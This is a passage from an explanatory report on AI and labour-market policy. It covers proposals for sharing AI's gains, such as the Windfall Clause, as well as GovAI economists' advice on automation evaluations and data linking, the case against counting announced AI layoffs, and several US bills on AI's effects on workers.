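Rich countries or companies could share the means to build AI, including computing power, data, technical training and knowledge of how to train models. Local developers could then build systems for languages and problems that large companies neglect. But computing power is of little use without engineers, and engineers often emigrate. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Computing power is also expensive, and leading countries restrict exports of advanced chips for strategic reasons. Sharing computing power widely could also help someone build a dangerous system.

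**Access to finished AI systems.** Governments could subsidize access, and companies could charge less in poorer countries or release models that anyone can download. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income per person in low-income countries. Regional prices would help, but users in rich countries could disguise their location to pay less, and some AI companies were already losing money. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access. Wider access to powerful models could also make misuse easier. Some of these measures may be unnecessary, because prices have been falling fast and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models.

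AI's gains could be shared as money. Companies could give away part of their profits, or governments could tax those profits and spend more on foreign aid. An international fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. It would earn most when AI companies were most profitable, which may also be when AI was disrupting the most jobs. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, but companies have duties to their shareholders, and voters often resist foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7% of national income. Donors would also have to decide whether to pay people directly or pay their governments, some of which might misuse the money.

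How countries share AI's benefits could also affect competition between them. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a country guaranteed a share of the profits would have less reason to rush out unsafe AI of its own. Sharing the technology could instead encourage rushing, because a country too far behind to compete might then have a chance of winning. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for development, while governments discuss the more ambitious ones.

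### The Windfall Clause

When GovAI was still part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, its researchers proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extreme future profits to benefit people worldwide. They defined a windfall as annual profits of roughly 1% of world output or more, and they found no company that had ever reached that level.

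The illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. The table applies them to an invented company that earns a $2 trillion profit in a year when world output is $100 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Donation rate | Company's profit in this bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
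| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would give away $209 billion, or about 10% of its profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing.

One objection is that a company with a real chance of such profits has little reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an early promise costs little, because the windfall is unlikely and far off, while the company benefits at once from a better reputation with employees, customers and governments. It might also avoid harsher taxes or nationalization later. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward and put the expected cost, discounted to 2019, at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They took 10% off for each year of delay, whereas the usual way to discount at 10%, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about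 $1.1 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies will be less willing to sign the clause once a windfall looks likely. Investors may also prefer competitors that haven't signed. The researchers suggest giving new investors a claim on profits that comes before the donations, but concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues support such taxes but doubt that governments would agree to share the revenue globally, since national taxes mostly benefit the taxing country's own citizens.

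No major AI company had adopted a windfall clause by the start of 2025, according to the outcome of a Metaculus forecasting question, AABoyles's *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020). OpenAI came closest with its "capped-profit" structure, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and sent anything beyond that to a nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a set level.

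OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025. According to Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, its nonprofit foundation then held 26% of the new company. That stake entitles the foundation to about a quarter of any profits paid to shareholders, even modest ones. But if profits became extreme, the foundation would receive much less than under the old structure, which gave the nonprofit everything above the cap.

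## What they advise governments to measure and do

Taxes, profit-sharing contracts and help for displaced workers all take a long time to arrange. Much of the advice GovAI's economists give governments is therefore about spotting AI's effects on jobs early and having help ready before workers need it.

### Testing AI on real work

In *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* (2024), Manning argued for automation evaluations, which test how well AI systems do real work tasks in order to forecast their effects on jobs. Manning uses the term broadly to include both exposure scores and trials in which workers use AI. The scores cover the whole economy but rely on raters' judgments, while the trials measure real work but cover only a few tasks at a time. In one trial, programmers finished a coding task in 55.8% less time with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. Manning wanted tests that combine the breadth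 of the scores with the trials' grounding in real work.

Researchers could run much larger trials across many occupations, but these would be expensive. A cheaper option is to have an AI system do the tasks alone. To test how well it writes professional email, researchers would collect a representative set of messages, such as a polite rejection and an invitation to a workshop, and have the system write them. People who know the work would grade the results, and researchers might later use those grades to train another AI system to do the grading. Preparing the tasks is difficult because the descriptions in O\*NET are short, so researchers would have to break them into smaller steps and invent realistic situations for each.

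A test of an AI system provides only one of the numbers researchers need to forecast its effect on working hours, and they have to estimate the rest. Suppose an insurance clerk spends 40% of the day on letters, and a test shows that an AI system writes 90% of them acceptably. The clerk must check every letter, which takes a quarter as long as writing one, and rewrite the bad ones from scratch. Letters then take 0.40 × (0.25 + 0.10), or 14% of the old working day, which saves 26%. If insurers with half the industry's clerks adopt the system, the average saving is 13%. If lower prices then bring in 5% more business, total clerical hours fall by about 9%, but if they bring in 15% more, hours hardly change.

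Adoption is one of the hardest parts to estimate. A firm may first have to train its staff, change its procedures or buy expensive equipment, and a system that works may still cost more than the people it would replace. Manning points to an MIT study of which tasks were worth automating with computer vision at current costs.

Testing today's tasks can also miss changes in how people do the work. Electric street lighting made the lamplighter's tasks unnecessary rather than automating them one by one. A test of whether a machine could climb a ladder and light a gas lamp would have suggested that the job was safe.

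Manning suggests measuring effects on whole firms through "staged release", in which an AI company gives some customers a new system before others. Researchers could then compare productivity and hiring at firms with and without access. The comparison would be most convincing if the AI company chose the early firms at random, since firms that volunteer may already be growing faster or slower than the rest.

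Manning acknowledged in 2024 that no existing method could make reliable predictions and that better forecasts might not lead to better policy, because economic policies involve uncertain trade-offs and political disputes.

### Collecting and linking data

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Manning (2025), in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, replied in a personal capacity. Most of the specific requests concerned data:

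- The Census Bureau should again ask firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which could collect answers from tens of thousands of firms every two weeks. It had done so from September 2023 to February 2024.
- AI companies should regularly publish anonymized data on how people use their systems, including use by businesses. Anthropic had recently begun to publish some.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics should report every quarter which occupations people move between. Existing figures showed only moves between industries.
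- The government should track AI use, hiring and job losses in the occupations that seem most vulnerable, partly to check whether the predictions about them are right.
- Researchers should have secure remote access to confidential census data. Approval took months, and some then had to travel to a government facility to use the data.

Manning also asked the Department of Labor to explore an assistance program for workers displaced by automation. The program could borrow from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who lost jobs to foreign trade, and expand if the data showed more displacement. Other recommendations were to teach people to use AI, give more workers access to AI tools, and bring officials, companies and researchers together to plan for different scenarios. This group would choose measures of disruption and decide in advance how to respond to each level of disruption.

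The Action Plan, published in July 2025, ordered the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), which GovAI also published, proposes a design for it. The Hub would get usage data from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and data on jobs, pay and hiring from companies such as ADP and LinkedIn. Federal surveys would measure whether households use AI and how much firms spend on it. A small committee of outside economists would then analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

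The plan is valuable because it links data on AI use with data on employment. Usage records may show that people use AI for bookkeeping, and payroll records show whether firms hire fewer bookkeepers, but neither source shows both. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen made one such link by comparing young workers' employment with how people used Claude in each occupation. But one AI company's usage records cover only its own customers, so a bookkeeper who switches to a competitor's product disappears from them. GovAI also has a joint project with researchers at Oxford and Stanford on using AI companies' usage data.

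CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026) reported in June that the department planned to open the Hub "in the coming months". The department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said that many of the companies involved had never shared data with the government in this way. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page says that the Hub will combine public and private data, as the 2025 paper recommended. This overlap doesn't show that the paper influenced the department, which could easily have had the same idea independently.

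### Why layoff announcements are a poor guide

Newspapers often rely on a simpler measure, the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

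In *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), GovAI research scholar Amelia Michael argues against using counts of announced AI layoffs to measure AI's effect on employment. Companies have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and to hide it. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy.

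Michael's other objections would apply even if the reports were honest, because they concern jobs that the reports leave out. In a hypothetical case, an insurer lays off 50 clerks because of AI and hires 20 people to run the new system. It cuts its prices and takes customers from a competitor, which lays off 40 people and blames weak sales. A new company that depends on AI hires 60. The count of AI layoffs is 50, but AI's net effect is a loss of 10 jobs. The count can also understate the losses, because a drop in hiring like the one in the payroll study involves no layoffs to announce.

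The counts can still show which industries are talking about AI. According to Giella, those citing it in November included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies.

### Six bills in Congress

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (Manning and Mittal, June 2026) identifies six bills from the year to mid-March 2026 that explicitly aimed to measure or address AI's effects on workers.

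- **AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act.** Major companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish its findings, according to ESG Dive. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025.
- **Workforce of the Future Act.** Three departments would report on which jobs and groups AI is likely to affect. The bill would also authorize up to $160 million in education grants and $90 million to support the workers most affected, as described in Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025).
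- **AI Workforce PREPARE Act.** The government would collect much more data on AI and jobs and publish forecasts for particular occupations.
- **AI Workforce Training Act.** Employers would get a tax credit for training their workers in AI.
- **Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act.** Grants would pay for pilot programs to train workers who have lost jobs to automation or are likely to.
- **Economy of the Future Commission Act.** A commission of lawmakers and industry leaders would send Congress two reports within 13 months, covering training, unemployment insurance and taxes, according to MeriTalk.

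The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* comes closest to what Manning asked for. It would establish the Hub in law, encourage AI companies to share usage data, track moves between occupations and study remote access for researchers. It would also offer prizes for new tests of how well AI can do or assist with people's work, with $7 million for what are in effect automation evaluations. This overlap is not evidence that Manning influenced the bill. The sponsors' announcement, Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Banks, Hassan, Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Better Forecast AI's Impact* (2025), quotes the head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation but does not mention GovAI.

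The bill's forecasts would be unusually easy to check. For at least 15 occupations, the government would publish a range for employment two, four and eight years ahead. The range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so actual employment should fall inside it about 60% of the time. The department would later score each forecast and compare it with a simple alternative, such as an extension of the past trend or a language model's forecast.

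The bill requires a "proper" scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One standard rule for such a range adds its width to five times the distance by which it missed, and a lower score is better. If forecasters predict 2.0 to 2.4 million office clerks and the true number is 1.9 million, the score is 0.4 + 5 × 0.1, or 0.9. A range of 1.8 to 2.6 million would have scored 0.8. The rule therefore penalizes both overconfidence and ranges too wide to be useful.

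All this is fairly cheap. The amounts in the bill total $53.5 million through fiscal year 2030, and a third of that is for the forecasts.

The bill's sponsors sought support for it at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and the workforce on July 29, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), most of the experts played down the risk of mass unemployment and expected larger changes in the tasks and skills within jobs. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center supported the bill and asked for standard definitions so that researchers could compare results. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file, which would show which jobs are growing or shrinking. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring based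 on skills, warned that firms may stop developing their own future managers if they automate the demanding parts of a job.

The hearing is the latest recorded step for any of the six bills, and as of early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress had passed any of them. The commission bill had gained a House version in April, announced in Representative Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026).

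### Two doubts about the bills

Mittal and Manning question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to be displaced. The PREPARE Act would require employers to estimate what percentage of the job losses in a mass layoff AI caused, if AI was a "substantial factor". But an insurer that cuts 200 jobs after buying AI software, losing a large contract and closing an office can't observe how many it would have cut without the software. The bill would accept any estimate made in good faith. Asking every employer the same question would still be better than relying on voluntary announcements, but most of Michael's objections would remain.

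The same problem affects any assistance program limited to workers displaced by AI. A clerk who was laid off because the employer lost customers to a competitor with better software has also lost a job because of AI, but may be unable to prove it. The PREPARE Act would fund a study of such a program, including how much evidence workers should have to provide and whether to give some of them preliminary approval.

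They also doubt whether training pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came faster or were more severe than those of earlier technologies. If training cost $5,000 per person, $90 million from the Workforce of the Future Act would pay for 18,000 people, about 0.5% of the 3.3 million workers in Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable occupations. A pilot of that size could test whether the training works, but Congress would still have to find the money, teachers and places to expand it.

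Mittal and Manning recommend strengthening existing support such as unemployment insurance, designing policies that can expand or contract with AI's effects, and planning for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labor market. Unemployment insurance avoids much of the attribution problem because laid-off workers don't have to show that AI was the cause. But it usually depends on past earnings, so it would not help most graduates who can't find a first job.

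A later bill shows what an adjustable policy might look like. In October 2026, Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

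An automatic trigger means Congress doesn't have to pass a new law during a crisis, but a trigger based on overall unemployment could miss a shock to a few occupations. The US labor force has roughly 170 million people, so if all 3.3 million vulnerable workers lost their jobs at once, the national unemployment rate would rise by about two percentage points. Starting from 4% or 5%, it would stay well below 8.5%, even though secretaries and clerks would have suffered severe job losses. This is a reason to collect data by occupation, as Manning has recommended since 2025.

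### Whether to wait for better data

The PREPARE Act's sponsors want to start with data, and Hickenlooper said at the July hearing that "informed policy starts with good data." Palagashvili told the senators that early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. Committing large sums now could send help to the wrong people. For example, an aid program based on Manning and Aguirre's index would mostly help clerical workers and do little for young people shut out of programming jobs.

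Others think waiting is the greater risk. Wyden argues that Congress should repair unemployment insurance before the next crisis. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax large technology companies to pay for a federal trust fund for workers. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who helped build internet platforms, supports the bill and is quoted in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) as saying that policy arrived years after the platforms' effects. A joint statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, says that workers "cannot afford to wait".

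Mittal and Manning warn that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste money, while doing too little could leave workers without help to learn new skills and find other jobs. How long Congress can safely wait depends on how quickly AI's effects arrive, and the PREPARE Act's deadlines are slow by that standard. The first figures on moves between occupations would be due 18 months after the bill became law, and the study of an assistance program after two years. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, it might not have that study until January 2029, and would only then begin to design the program.

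The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because governments can provide some kinds of help without the missing data. Congress could modernize unemployment insurance now, which would also help people who lose their jobs for other reasons. There is a stronger case for delaying programs limited to workers displaced by AI, because nobody yet has a reliable way to decide who qualifies.
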